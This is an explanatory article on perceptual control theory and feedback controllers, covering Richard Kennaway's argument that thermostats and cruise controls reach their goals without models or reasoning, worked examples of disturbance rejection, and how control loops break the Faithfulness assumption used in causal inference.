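# Perceptual control theory and the claim that control systems succeed without reasoning

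## What is a feedback controller, and what does perceptual control theory say?

A feedback controller measures some quantity, compares the measurement with a target value, and acts on the world to shrink the difference. Room thermostats, cruise control and the voltage regulator in a computer's power supply work this way, as do many processes in the body, such as the regulation of blood sugar. Perceptual control theory (PCT), which the American physicist and control engineer William T. Powers (1926–2013) began to develop in the 1950s, extends the idea to all behaviour and treats a person or an animal as a large stack of such controllers. Richard Kennaway, a mathematician who works with the theory, has argued that controllers reach their goals without reasoning and without any model of the world. Several theorems, and a good deal of research on human movement, appear to show the opposite.

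### The loop

A thermostat that keeps a living room at about 20 degrees is a feedback controller. The room's temperature is the controlled variable, the quantity in the world that the controller keeps near a chosen value. A sensor, which in older thermostats is a strip of two metals that bends as it warms, turns that temperature into a signal inside the device. Perceptual control theory (PCT) calls this signal the perception, p, but the word implies no awareness. The reference, r, is the value at which the controller keeps its perception, and the householder sets it with a dial. The error is r − p. The output, o, is what the controller does to the world in response to the error, which here is switching a boiler on or off. The boiler, radiators, air and walls make up the plant, the part of the world that carries the output's effect to the controlled variable. Anything else that warms or cools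 the room, such as sunshine, an open window or guests, is a disturbance, d.

In cruise control, the controlled variable is the car's speed, the reference is the speed the driver sets, and the output is the throttle position. Hills, headwinds and extra passengers are disturbances.

These parts form a loop, because the output changes the controlled variable, which changes the perception, which changes the output again. The loop controls something only if its feedback is negative. Powers, Clark and McFarland (1960), in *A General Feedback Theory of Human Behavior*, define feedback as negative when the functions around the loop tend to bring the perception closer to the reference, whatever the error. If a thermostat were wired backwards, so that it fired the boiler when the room was too warm, the loop would have the same parts but positive feedback, and the temperature would keep rising above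 the reference until the boiler reached its limit.

### Rules for turning error into output

A thermostat follows a crude rule, which Kennaway (2009), in *Without models*, writes as "turn on if below T1, turn off if above T2". Between the two thresholds the switch stays as it was, which keeps the boiler from turning on and off every few seconds. With thresholds of 20 and 21 degrees, the room's temperature rises and falls between them for as long as the weather is cold. *Homeostasis Control and Causal Models* (2025) treats the idea that feedback holds its variable constant as a common misunderstanding in engineering and biology. The thermostat is a simple counterexample, because its switch changes only when the temperature drifts past a threshold.

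A cruise control can do better because a throttle has many positions. The proportional rule is

o = c(r − p)

where c is the gain, the constant that sets how strongly the output responds to the error. Suppose the reference is 50 mph and the gain opens the throttle by 10 percent for each mph of shortfall. If the car needs a 20 percent throttle to hold its speed on the flat, it will settle at 48 mph, because only an error of 2 mph produces that much throttle. On a hill that calls for 40 percent it will settle at 46. Doubling the gain halves both shortfalls. A designer cannot go on raising it forever, though, since the engine takes time to respond, and a controller that reacts too strongly to a stale error will overshoot, correct too hard the other way, and start to oscillate. Anyone who has fought with a shower whose water takes five seconds to change temperature has met the problem.

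Engineers deal with the leftover error by adding two terms, which gives the PID controller (proportional, integral, derivative):

o = c₁e + c₂∫e dt + c₃ de/dt, with e = r − p

The integral term grows with the sum of past error. While the car is even slightly slow on the hill, the sum keeps rising and the throttle keeps opening. The term stops changing only when the error reaches zero, and by then it supplies the 40 percent on its own. The derivative term responds to how fast the error is changing. When the car is closing quickly on 50 mph, it eases the throttle back early, which reduces the overshoot. According to Kennaway, cruise controls typically use nothing more complicated than proportional or PID control.

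A feedforward controller senses a disturbance directly and acts before the disturbance has changed the controlled variable. For example, a heating system might use a thermometer on the outside wall and raise the boiler's output whenever the night turns cold. It can respond sooner than a thermostat because the room doesn't have to cool first. But someone has to work out beforehand how much heat each outdoor temperature requires, and the outside thermometer can't detect that a guest has left the window open. Engineers therefore usually combine feedforward with a feedback loop that corrects its errors. Chemical plants often do this, with one sensor on the incoming material and another on the product.

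### Behaviour as the control of perception

Control engineering was well established by the 1940s, and Norbert Wiener, W. Ross Ashby and others in the movement called cybernetics had already applied it to living things. Psychologists also used it, mostly to study pilots and gunners. According to Marken's *The Study of Living Control Systems*, these studies put the reference outside the person, in the target or the instrument, and treated the person as a component that receives an error and produces an action. Powers put the reference and the comparison inside the person. On his account, an organism has its own targets, and researchers should find out which perceptions it keeps at which values.

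The theory first appeared in the two-part 1960 paper. Powers's *Behavior: The Control of Perception* (1973) made it known and states the thesis in its preface: "Behavior is the process by which organisms control their input sensory data."

Powers thought that people control their perceptions and not, as we usually assume, their actions. Marken's example of drinking tea shows why. The cup gets lighter with every sip, so the muscles have to pull differently each time to bring it to the lips. The actions vary while the perceived result stays the same. If the nervous system issued a fixed command to the muscles instead, the result would change whenever the load did. Powers thought the idea of commanding an action was fundamentally confused. He described the body as a set of jointed sticks held up by elastic bands, and argued that no muscle tension, however accurately the brain produced it, would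 have one and only one effect on the world.

One of Kennaway's exercises for readers makes the same point with a much simpler system. A thermostat turns the heating on at 20 degrees and off at 21, and it is 10 degrees outside. A candle placed nearby keeps the thermostat 5 degrees warmer than the rest of the room. Kennaway asks what happens to the room and to the thermostat.

Suppose the room is at 20.5 degrees when the candle is lit. The candle warms the thermostat to 25.5, well above its upper threshold of 21, and the heating stays off. The room loses heat to the cold outside, and the thermostat cools with it, staying 5 degrees warmer than the room. When the thermostat falls to 20, the heating switches on, with the room at 15. When the thermostat reaches 21, the heating switches off, with the room at 16. The room then cycles between 15 and 16 degrees until the candle burns out, while the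 thermostat cycles between 20 and 21 as it did before. One reader worked out these figures, and Kennaway confirmed the general answer that the candle lowers the room's temperature but leaves the thermostat's where it was.

The thermostat controls its perception, which is the temperature at its sensor. This normally keeps the room warm because the sensor and the sofa are at the same temperature. When the candle warms the sensor, the thermostat still controls the sensor's temperature, so the room gets colder. It can do this only while its output has enough effect. If it were 17 degrees outside, the room could not cool to 16, and the sensor would stay at 22 or above even with the boiler off. Powers and colleagues made this point generally in 1960. A feedback system acts only on the signals that reach it through its input, and its effects on the environment, which are what an observer sees, are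 incidental to bringing those signals to their reference.

### The quarrel with stimulus and response

Powers was writing against behaviourism, the school of psychology that explained behaviour as responses to stimuli. In his theory, what an experimenter calls a stimulus is usually a disturbance. The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, gives the example of a sugary meal. The meal disturbs the level of glucose in the blood, which the body is already holding steady, rather than simply triggering a response.

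The difference affects how one interprets an experiment. In a paper reprinted in *Living Control Systems*, Powers (1989) reanalysed a 1959 study in which T. Verhave trained rats to press a lever a fixed number of times within a time limit or receive a shock. With eight presses required, one rat pressed 5.4 times a minute when the limit was five minutes and 70.8 times a minute when it was fifteen seconds. Powers pointed out that pressing also changes the chance of a shock, so the curve between those points mixes the rat's properties with those of the apparatus. A behaviourist would treat the curve as a law about the rat alone. Powers modelled the rat as pressing in proportion to the probability of shock. With two constants chosen to fit the data, the model matched the observed rates to within about one press a minute. With the same constants, it did equally well for a second rat that had to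 press only once. Increasing the model rat's sensitivity to shock fifteenfold raised its pressing rate by only 37 percent.

The data came from only two rats, and Powers had to assume how irregular the pressing was because Verhave had not recorded it. But the point about the curve hardly depends on how well the model fits the data. When feedback is strong, the relation between stimulus and response mostly describes how the environment links the animal's responses back to its stimuli, so an experimenter who takes it for a description of the animal is mistaken.

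### The hierarchy

A single loop with a fixed reference could produce only limited behaviour, so PCT explains richer behaviour by stacking loops. The theory's most distinctive feature, after the thesis itself, is that a higher controller's output sets the reference of the controllers below it. The higher controller does not move the muscles or switch the lower controllers off. Powers and colleagues say of a second-order system that its output "is not a muscular force, but a goal" for the first-order systems, which then do whatever is needed to bring their own perceptions to it.

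PCT rules out the more obvious arrangement, in which both levels act on the same thing, because control systems with their outputs tied together work against each other. In another exercise, Kennaway imagines a cruise control set to 50 mph that fails to disengage when the driver brakes. Gentle braking leaves the speed unchanged because the cruise control opens the throttle to compensate. If the driver keeps trying to slow to 40, the throttle opens further and the driver brakes harder until something breaks. Turning the dial down to 40 would slow the car without this conflict, and a higher level in PCT controls a lower one in the same way, by changing its target.

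Slate Star Codex's *Book Review*, a blogger's assessment of the 1973 book, gives the example of a driver keeping a certain distance from the car in front on the motorway. On an icy road, a higher system that controls the risk of an accident sets a larger target distance. The system that controls distance then sets a different target pressure on the accelerator, and still lower systems adjust the leg muscles without the driver thinking about them.

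In the second part of the 1960 paper, Powers and colleagues describe a two-person demonstration. One person holds out an arm, and the other rests a hand on it and gives a sudden downward push. The first person is told to swing the arm down as fast as possible on feeling the push, but the arm springs back up before it goes down. Powers and colleagues interpret this as the fast loop in the spine restoring the arm to its old reference before the slower loop above has had time to send a new one, and they say the subject cannot suppress the rebound by trying. They found that each further level reacts more slowly than the one below.

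The 1960 paper had six levels, the 1973 book had nine, and later versions have eleven. The book's nine are intensity, sensation, configuration, transition, sequence, relationship, program, principle and system concept. A LessWrong summary of the book, *Behavior* (2015), gives examples of the first five, in order: muscle tension, bending the wrist, holding the hand in a particular shape, letting a sung note rise at a steady rate, and walking somewhere. The chain of references has to end somewhere, and Powers ended it outside the hierarchy, in a separate system that monitors quantities vital to the organism. According to the theory, learning occurs when these quantities stray from their inborn reference values and the system rearranges the control loops, perhaps at random, until the quantities recover.

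The theory's lowest levels are fairly well supported. Physiologists accept that loops through the spinal cord regulate muscle tension, and the Slate Star Codex review finds Powers most convincing there. It is much less clear what it would mean to control a perception of honesty or communism, which would belong to the top two levels. The review imagines testing whether a man who eats chocolate every day controls his chocolate intake. If the nearest shop closes and he walks to one farther away, the answer seems to be yes. If he eats cupcakes instead, a defender of the theory can reply that he was controlling his food intake. That reply is a legitimate way to find out what he controls, and researchers in the field use the same procedure, disturbing one candidate variable after another to see which one resists. But it doesn't test whether he is a control system in the first place. Powers himself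 called the result "a model nearly devoid of specific behavioral content" and left it to others to supply the content. Most psychologists have not done so, and the theory remains the work of a small research community.

### How the question reached a forum on rationality

Kennaway came across Powers's book in the mid-1990s. He built a simulated walking robot on its principles and later wrote the mathematical appendix to another of Powers's books. In 2009 he raised the subject on LessWrong, a discussion forum that had grown up around the writings of the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. Its regulars treated Bayesian reasoning as the standard for good thinking. In Bayesian updating, you revise your beliefs by multiplying the probability of each hypothesis by the probability of the observation if that hypothesis were true, then rescaling the results so that they add up to one. Some writers on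 the forum went further and called this the essence of all successful action, arguing that nobody can steer the world towards a goal without beliefs that track the world. Kennaway found both this view and PCT persuasive but could not reconcile them, because a thermostat steers a small part of the world and has no hypotheses to update. He asked the forum either to explain the thermostat's success in Bayesian terms or to show why it can't be explained that way.

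## What does Kennaway mean by saying that control systems succeed arationally?

Kennaway made his case in two posts. *What is control theory, and why do you need to know about it?* appeared on 28 April 2009 and ended with his challenge to the forum. The replies convinced him that one point had to be settled first, so he posted *Without models* on 4 May.

Kennaway was responding to an account of intelligence in Yudkowsky's *Mundane Magic* (2008), published a year earlier. The playful essay describes ordinary human abilities as if they were spells and ranks what it calls the Ultimate Power highest. People with this power have "a smaller, imperfect echo of the entire universe" inside them, which they use to find a path to the future they want. Kennaway replied that a thermostat has a little of this power, since it also brings about a chosen state of the world, but contains no such echo.

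### The view from inside the controller

Kennaway asks the reader to imagine doing a controller's job, to show how little information a controller has. Aliens have locked you in a cell with a meter, a red mark on the meter's scale, and a knob. You have to keep the needle at the mark. You can't see out, and you don't know what the needle measures or what the knob does outside the cell. Sometimes the needle drifts, and you turn the knob to bring it back.

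The needle is the perception, the mark is the reference and the knob is the output. A thermostat turns the heating on or off depending on which side of the mark the needle is on, and a cruise control turns its knob further the further the needle is from the mark. In Kennaway's definition, the output of a control system depends only on the perception and the reference, and possibly on their past values and rates of change. Anything else, such as the weather or the weight of the car, can affect the output only by changing the perception.

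### What a controller can do without

Kennaway says that almost everyone who first encounters control systems assumes that such a system must contain a model of what it controls, detect or foresee disturbances, and use both to calculate what to do. He calls this mistake the *pons asinorum* of the subject, after the early theorem in Euclid that traditionally defeated weak students.

Kennaway begins with the word "model", which he uses as engineers do in model-based control, for signals inside the controller that relate to one another as the corresponding quantities outside do. A heating controller would have a model in this sense if it stored numbers for the indoor temperature, the outdoor temperature and the boiler's heat, and calculated from them how warm the room would be in an hour. An old thermostat has a strip of metal and a pair of contacts. Its designer had to know that the boiler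 should come on when the room is cold, and that it was powerful enough for the house, but no part of the thermostat represents either fact. The designer of a cruise control likewise chose the gain with the engine's response in mind, but in the car the gain is a single number that multiplies the error, and nothing in the device calculates how the engine will respond. Several readers thought that this number, or the whole design, amounted to an implicit model, and the two sides argued about the word at length.

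Kennaway also denies that a controller needs to know about the disturbances. A cruise control senses only the car's speed, which may fall because of a hill, a headwind or a dragging brake. The device can't tell these causes apart, and it doesn't need to, because opening the throttle corrects for all of them.

Finally, Kennaway denies that a controller needs to predict anything. A thermostat that doesn't detect whether the sun is shining can hardly predict that it will come out in ten minutes. According to Kennaway, the designer predicted that switching on the boiler would warm the room, and the thermostat works without making that prediction itself.

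Kennaway denies only that a control system must contain a model, sense disturbances or predict. He accepts that engineers build controllers that do these things. A heating system with a thermometer on the outside wall is therefore no counterexample, because he needs only to show that other heating systems work without one. When he later restated the claim, he added that in some cases models and predictions are of no practical use. He also complained that his critics kept replacing his claim with the claim that models are never useful, which he had never made.

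### The cruise control that fails

Kennaway's best argument about prediction comes from what controllers do when they fail. Suppose a car with the earlier cruise control, set to 50 mph with a gain of 10 percent throttle per mph, goes down a very steep hill. The rule o = c(r − p) gives a throttle of minus 50 percent at 55 mph and minus 100 percent at 60 mph. The throttle can't go below zero, so it stays shut and the car keeps gaining speed. A driver who took a foot off the accelerator and found the car still speeding up would realise this wasn't working and brake, but a simple cruise control keeps applying its rule. Similarly, a thermostat keeps the boiler off in a heatwave, even though this can't cool the room when the air outside is hotter than the reference.

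A PID controller can do worse. While the throttle is shut, its integral term keeps adding up the error, although the sum can no longer affect the car. By the bottom of the hill the sum is large and negative, which can hold the throttle closed until the car has slowed well below 50. Engineers call this windup and have to add something to the design to prevent it, because the basic rule applies in the same way whether or not the output has any effect.

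This is good evidence that these devices don't predict, but weaker evidence that they don't contain models. A cruise control compares the car's speed with the speed the driver chose, not with a forecast, so no forecast can turn out wrong. But an engineer could build a machine that calculates the throttle from a detailed model of the car and never checks the result, and that machine would also carry on unchanged down the hill. Finding out whether a cruise control contains a model therefore requires looking at its parts.

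### "Arational" and the proof by example

Kennaway calls control systems arational because they work without beliefs, inference or the weighing of reasons. A complete description of what happens inside a thermostat, for example, would mention metal, contacts and current, but no conclusions. Something is irrational, by contrast, if it reasons badly, like a gambler who thinks that a run of losses makes a win more likely. Philosophers of action also use "arational" for some things that people do out of strong emotion, without believing that the act will serve a purpose, but Kennaway isn't concerned with emotion.

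Kennaway was interested in the combination of arationality, which a stone also has, with success. He writes that control systems "win while being entirely arational", and winning was the forum's own test of rationality. He describes their success as funnelling reality into a narrow path in configuration space, the set of all possible states of the world. For example, a thermostat keeps a living room between 20 and 21 degrees over a winter when, without heating, it might be at any temperature between 2 and 18.

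Some readers objected that plenty of ordinary physical systems do the same. A weight hanging on a spring returns to its place after a knock, and nobody calls that an achievement. Kennaway had partly anticipated this objection in the first post, where he contrasted a controller with a nail that holds something down. Unlike the nail, a controller draws on a source of energy to push back, and it has a reference that somebody can change. However, a spring is closer to a controller than a nail is. A motor that pushes a weight back with a force proportional to its displacement follows the same rule as a spring, apart from friction and delay. But the comparison does little to weaken Kennaway's claim, because if nobody thinks a spring has to reason to bring a weight back, it is hard to see why a motor following the same rule should have to.

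Kennaway calls controllers a "proof by example" because a single instance can refute a universal claim. One thermostat is enough to refute the claim that nothing can steer the world towards a goal without reasoning, provided that the thermostat really does steer and doesn't reason.

The universal claim Kennaway had in mind goes further than Yudkowsky's best-known argument on the subject. In *Searching for Bayes-Structure* (2008), Yudkowsky considers a mind that starts with no information about some part of its surroundings and ends up with ten bits, enough to pick out one possibility from about a thousand. He argues that it must have met evidence and processed at least some of it in the direction Bayes' theorem requires. Otherwise it would have created information from nothing, which would break the second law of thermodynamics. He concludes that any mind that arrives at true beliefs must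 be doing something at least vaguely Bayesian.

Yudkowsky's argument is about belief. It extends to action only if successful action depends on true beliefs, and Kennaway's thermostat example casts doubt on that assumption. If the thermostat keeps the room warm without believing anything, then Yudkowsky could be right about every mind that forms beliefs and his argument still wouldn't cover every way of reaching goals.

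Kennaway's challenge was therefore fair, and it held the forum to a standard that Yudkowsky had set. Yudkowsky had warned that people who call a process Bayesian without being able to say how have "nothing but a password". Kennaway wrote that "Bayes!" explains nothing until somebody applies the mathematics to the specific case. For a cruise control, that would mean stating the hypotheses, their prior probabilities and the evidence, then showing that the throttle setting follows from them. Kennaway had looked for such an analysis of controllers in general and found one author who attempted it, but he couldn't follow the author's work despite having mathematical training. He knew that engineers sometimes use Bayesian methods to design controllers, but pointed out that most controllers in use are PID controllers tuned by hand.

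He also suggested that if no Bayesian explanation exists, Bayesian reasoning may be like arithmetic, a skill that our brains can learn but that has little to do with how they work.

### Four claims

Kennaway's writings on the subject contain at least four claims, each bolder than the one before:

1. Some working controllers contain no model of what they control.
2. The success of these controllers involves no reasoning.
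3. Everything a brain does consists of control systems, and only experiments can show how far these use models.
4. People greatly overestimate the benefit of putting models in controllers.

One working controller that contains no model is enough to show that such controllers exist. To check a controller for a model, you list the signals inside it and see whether any of them relate to one another as the quantities outside do. A proof that every working controller must contain a model would overturn the result, and several theorems are reputed to show this. How strongly they count against Kennaway depends on the definition of "model" used in each theorem and on how well the controller is required to perform.

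The claim about reasoning needs separate support, because a thermostat might contain no model and still owe its success to the person who designed it. At the end of his first post, Kennaway listed this among the questions he had yet to discuss. Examining the device won't settle the matter, since the designer's reasoning would have taken place outside it. An explanation of how the thermostat keeps the room warm that didn't mention anyone's reasoning would support Kennaway. A worked Bayesian analysis that yielded a particular controller's rule would count against him, though it would leave open whether the controller carries out the analysis or only produces the same output.

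Kennaway's claim about brains is much larger, and the example of a thermostat can't support it. He wrote that it "appears inescapable" that everything a brain does consists of control systems. His main ground for including people is that we too are in the cell, because everything we perceive reaches the brain as nerve signals and everything we do leaves it the same way. But this would be equally true if the brain were a machine for turning stimuli into responses, so it gives no reason to prefer control systems.

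His example of steering a car is more persuasive. You can't keep to your lane if the windows are blacked out, if the steering linkage is broken or if you don't care where the car goes, but you can do it without knowing there is a crosswind. He admits you also have to know how to use the wheel to bring the view closer to the one you want. That is more knowledge than a thermostat has, though he thinks it is very little, because most people pick it up in their first lesson.

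The right way to test the claim is to disturb one variable after another, as researchers in the field already do, and see which ones people and animals defend. Activities with no obvious controlled variable, such as recognising a face, are harder cases for the claim. Kennaway explicitly left it to experiment whether the brain's controllers contain models. In the discussion of his first post, he wrote that people can certainly make models, but he doubted that evolution had built them into the machinery, since systems without them are generally simpler. This is a reasonable guess about where to look first, but a simpler design has an advantage only if it does the job well enough.

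The claim that people overestimate models comes from a much later thread, in which Kennaway disputed the idea that controllers in general benefit from having one. He said he meant models in the controller, not in the designer's head. He argued that when a thermostat turns the heating on, the boiler is already warming the room as fast as it can, so a model could not speed it up. The same thermostat also works well in many different rooms without being given a description of each one.

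Kennaway gave no measure of how highly people rate models, so it is hard to say whether they overrate them. But one can test how much a model helps by running controllers with and without one on the same plant and comparing their errors and the resources they use. The result will depend heavily on the plant chosen. A living room is easy to control because it warms slowly and the people in it don't mind a degree either way.

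## How can a controller cancel a disturbance it does not sense?

A controller can cancel a disturbance it doesn't sense because the disturbance changes the perception, and the controller responds to that. How well this works depends on a few numbers, which the last of Kennaway's exercises asks readers to find. The exercise joins the proportional rule to a very simple world:

o = c(r − p)

dp/dt = k·o + d

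As before, c is the gain. The constant k sets how fast each unit of output moves the perception, and d may change over time in any way. Kennaway asks how quickly and how accurately the controller rejects the disturbance.

### A cart on a moving belt

One example is a small motorised cart on a treadmill, with a ruler fixed beside it. The cart has to stay at the 20-centimetre mark, so r = 20, and a sensor reports its position, p. The belt carries the cart backwards at 4 centimetres a second, so d = −4, but no part of the cart measures this speed. The output is the voltage on the motor. Each volt drives the cart forwards at 2 centimetres a second relative to the belt, so k = 2. The controller supplies 5 volts for each centimetre of shortfall, so c = 5.

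Putting the first equation into the second gives

dp/dt = kc(r − p) + d

The cart stops moving relative to the ruler when the right-hand side is zero, which happens at p = r + d/(kc). Here kc is 10, so the cart rests at 20 − 0.4 = 19.6 centimetres. The error of 0.4 centimetres produces 2 volts, which drive the cart forwards at 4 centimetres a second, as fast as the belt carries it back.

The match is exact because the cart stays still beside the ruler only when the motor's speed matches the belt's. If the motor runs too slowly, the cart slips back, the error grows and the voltage rises. If it runs too fast, the cart creeps forwards and the voltage falls. The cart keeps moving until the two speeds match, and no part of the system has to work out the belt's speed.

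To see how long this takes, suppose the cart is at the mark when the belt starts. Its position t seconds later is

p(t) = 19.6 + 0.4e^(−10t)

The cart's distance from its resting place shrinks to about 37 percent of its value every tenth of a second. This interval, 1/(kc), is the loop's time constant. After half a second the cart is within three thousandths of a centimetre of its resting place. If somebody changes the reference to 30, the cart moves there with the same time constant and again stops 0.4 centimetres short.

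The time constant in the exercise is therefore 1/(kc), and the steady offset is d/(kc). A higher gain reduces both. These equations put no limit on the gain because they leave out the delays of a real motor and sensor. An integral term would remove the offset.

### What the rule has to get right

We can now give the cart wheels twice as large, so that each volt moves it twice as fast, and then wheels half the original size. The controller stays the same, and the belt still runs at 4 centimetres a second.

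| k | Resting position | Offset | Output (volts) | Motor speed, k·o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19.2 | −0.8 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 19.6 | −0.4 | 2 | 4 |
| 4 | 19.8 | −0.2 | 1 | 4 |

The voltage changes by a factor of four, but the motor speed matches the belt's speed every time, and only the offset shows that anything has happened to the wheels.

Swapping the two wires to the motor, however, changes k to −2 and makes the feedback positive, as in the thermostat wired backwards. If the cart starts at the mark, it is 59 centimetres behind it after half a second and still accelerating.

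So the rule works only if its sign is right, the product kc is large enough for the desired accuracy, and the motor can reach 4 centimetres a second. If these conditions hold, the cart will stay within a centimetre of its mark even if the designer is badly wrong about the wheels.

A cart that measured the belt's speed and calculated the right voltage, without checking its own position, would need much better information. If its sensor read 4.1 instead of 4, the cart would creep forwards at 0.1 centimetres a second and be 6 centimetres out after a minute. With the larger wheels it would run forwards at 4 centimetres a second. Kennaway (2013), in *When causation does not imply correlation*, points out that every disturbance the sensor missed would also act unopposed. His further claim that no control is possible without sensing the controlled variable is a little too strong for systems that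 settle by themselves. A warm house loses heat faster than a cool one, so a house heated using only an outdoor thermometer would settle at a somewhat wrong temperature, whereas the cart would drift for ever.

### The limit of speed

The belt has run at a steady speed so far. Suppose instead that it swings back and forth, with d = 4 sin(ωt), where ω is the frequency in radians per second. With the motor off, the cart swings 4/ω centimetres to either side of its middle position. With the controller on, the swing is

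4/√(ω² + (kc)²)

When the disturbance oscillates at 1 radian per second, or about one cycle every six seconds, the controller reduces the swing from 4 centimetres to 0.40. At 10 radians per second, it reduces the swing only from 0.40 centimetres to 0.28, and at 100 it makes almost no difference.

The motor responds late because the cart has to move before the voltage can change. When the belt's speed varies at 1 radian per second, the motor lags about a sixtieth of a cycle behind it, which hardly matters. At 10 radians per second the lag is an eighth of a cycle, so much of each correction arrives after the belt's speed has changed. The motor's speed also peaks at only 2.8 centimetres a second, compared with 4 for the belt.

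Fast disturbances do little harm here, though, because the belt reverses before the cart has gone far. If the belt's speed never exceeds 4 centimetres a second in either direction, a cart that starts at its mark never moves more than 0.4 centimetres from it, whatever pattern the belt follows. The controller counteracts the slow changes, which would otherwise carry the cart furthest.

### A cause without a correlation

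Kennaway once asked LessWrong readers how three variables might be connected if A and C had a correlation stronger than −0.99 and B had no correlation with either. One reader worked out that A was a disturbance, C the output of a controller, and B the error between them. Surprisingly, A affects C only through B.

His 2013 paper gives the details. The controller in its first example differs from the cart's, because the error sets how fast the output changes:

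do/dt = c(r − p)

p = o + d

Kennaway set the reference to 0 and the gain to 100, which gives a time constant of a hundredth of a second. He fed in a smooth random disturbance that varied over about a second, and simulated the loop for 1,000 seconds. The correlation between output and disturbance was −0.999, while perception had a correlation of 0.002 with output and 0.043 with disturbance. He treats anything below about 0.05 as zero, since unrelated signals of this kind can easily show that much correlation in a run of this length.

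The correlation is strong because the controller keeps p close to zero. Since p is the sum of o and d, o must be close to −d.

For the correlation between output and perception, look at the first equation with r = 0. The perception is then −1/c times the rate of change of the output. Any variable that stays within bounds is uncorrelated, in the long run, with its own rate of change. To prove this, take a variable x that always lies between −M and M, and write x′ for its rate of change. Since x·x′ is the rate of change of x²/2, the average of x·x′ from time 0 to time T is

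(x(T)² − x(0)²)/2T

The top of this fraction can't be larger than M², so the average shrinks towards zero as T grows. The average of x′ is (x(T) − x(0))/T, which also shrinks towards zero. The covariance is the average of the product minus the product of the averages, so it shrinks towards zero too, and so does the correlation as long as x and x′ both keep varying.

Less formally, a variable that stays within bounds has to come back down through the levels it rose through. At any given level, its rate of change is positive on the way up and negative on the way down, and over time these cancel. The proof does not apply to exponential growth, which has no bound. The function eᵗ equals its own rate of change, so the two are perfectly correlated.

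The remaining figure, the correlation of 0.043 between p and d, also follows from the equations. Because d = p − o, and p is uncorrelated with o, the covariance of p with d equals the variance of p. Their correlation is therefore the standard deviation of p divided by that of d. Kennaway reports that the disturbance varied 23.2 times as much as the error, and 1/23.2 is 0.043. A better controller would make this correlation smaller.

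The cart on the belt behaves differently because, with a fixed reference, its voltage is always 5 times the error, so output and perception have a correlation of exactly −1. If the belt's speed changes slowly, the cart's distance from the mark rises and falls with it on a smaller scale, and perception and disturbance have a correlation close to +1. Kennaway contrasts his controller with a ball in a bowl, where the displacement and the restoring force are both proportional to the push. A proportional controller with a fixed reference has the same pattern as the ball, so a system can control without these correlations vanishing.

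Near-zero correlations return when the reference varies too. In another of Kennaway's simulations, which had a proportional controller much like the cart's, a moving reference and two separate disturbances, the correlation between output and perception was −0.041. The perception followed the reference, while the output mostly countered disturbances unrelated to the reference. A psychologist studying a person usually faces this situation, because the person's references may change and the psychologist can't see them.

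### The Faithfulness assumption

Kennaway was arguing against methods for inferring causes from statistics. Researchers draw each hypothesis as a graph, with arrows from causes to effects, and discard the graphs that don't fit the correlations in their data. They rely on two main assumptions. Under the Markov condition, variables with no causal connection are not correlated. Under Faithfulness, correlations are zero only where the graph makes that unavoidable, including correlations calculated with other variables held fixed. Kennaway shortens this to "no causation without correlation". If it holds, a researcher who finds two variables uncorrelated can remove the arrow between them.

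Faithfulness has well-known exceptions. *When Dependence Disappears*, a recent philosophical manuscript, repeats a standard one about contraceptive pills, which raise the risk of thrombosis but also prevent pregnancy, which raises the same risk. If the two effects were exactly equal, taking the pill would be uncorrelated with thrombosis despite being a cause of it. Defenders of Faithfulness reply that this balance would be an extraordinary coincidence, because the combinations of strengths that cancel perfectly have a probability of zero.

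This defence doesn't apply to Kennaway's controller. Output and perception stay uncorrelated whether the gain is 50, 100 or 200, and more data only brings the measured correlation closer to zero. A researcher who trusted Faithfulness would delete the true arrows, which run from disturbance to perception and in both directions between perception and output, and would link the disturbance directly to the output. In Kennaway's example of the candle beside the thermostat, someone who noticed that the furnace burned less whenever the candle was lit might make the same mistake and look for the part of the furnace that detects candles.

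A researcher who measures most of the disturbance can still learn little about the perception. The perception is exactly the sum of the output and the disturbance, so measuring both completely would be enough to recover it. But when Kennaway hid a tenth of the disturbance's variance in one simulation, the correlation between the perception and the output plus the measured disturbance dropped from 1 to 0.132. It dropped this far because the hidden part was about seven times as large as the variations in the perception.

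Kennaway accepts the obvious objection that the textbook methods exclude feedback loops from the start, so nobody should expect them to work here. He then examines several methods that other researchers had extended to loops or to changing systems, and argues that the assumptions of each one rule out his examples. He concludes that no method that needs Faithfulness can be applied to control systems. He recommends experiment instead, using the same test by disturbance that PCT researchers use to look for controlled variables.

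### What philosophers of causation reply

Weinberger (2023), in *Homeostasis and the Faithless Foundations of Causal Inference*, agrees that such failures are widespread and need no coincidence. His example is the Watt governor, a pair of weights that a steam engine spins. When the engine speeds up, the weights swing outwards and partly close the steam valve. A brief extra load slows the engine, and a chain of causes runs from that load to the engine's speed at every later moment. Yet once the governor has corrected the speed, it is uncorrelated with the load. The same happens even with a pendulum, whose position is uncorrelated with an earlier push once friction has brought it to rest.

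Weinberger doesn't think this harms causal inference. A researcher studying the engine over a few seconds needs a model of how the governor responds, while one studying it over an hour needs a model of the engine after it has settled, in which the brief load has no effect. On his account, turning on an oven in a room with a thermostat does not cause the room's long-run temperature, so a method that finds no connection over that period is correct. He even suggests that causal reasoning depends on failures of this kind, because if feedback didn't cancel the effects of most small events, everything would depend on everything else.

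*Homeostasis and Causal Control* (Weinberger, 2025) is relevant to the strong correlation between output and disturbance. The governor is a proportional controller, so, like the cart, it holds its controlled variable at a slightly different value for each load. Once it has settled, however, the steam supply exactly matches the load. Weinberger therefore treats the load as a cause of the steam supply over longer periods, acting through the feedback loop. The cart fits this description well, since its motor speed matches the belt whichever wheels it has. On this view, a researcher who draws an arrow from disturbance to output has found a real causal relation and missed only the steps in between.

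The missing steps matter if somebody interferes with them. If someone holds the cart at the 20-centimetre mark by hand, the error is zero, so the motor stops however fast the belt runs. The arrow from belt to motor was correct only while the cart was free to move. Weinberger makes the same point about the governor, and grants that a model of the settled system does not by itself show which interventions will break it. He avoids the difficulty by starting from a full model of the dynamics.

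Kennaway is concerned with a researcher who has no such model and may not know that a controller is present. The advice to choose the right time scale is sound, but the researcher needs suitable data to follow it. With measurements every few thousandths of a second, the researcher could compare the perception in Kennaway's first example with the rate of change of the output and find a perfect relation. With measurements every few seconds, the relation may be impossible to recover. Kennaway shows this with a capacitor, in which the current is proportional to the rate of change of the voltage. If the voltage varies at random and the researcher samples too slowly, voltage and current look like unrelated noise, and no other measure of dependence detects the relation better than correlation does.

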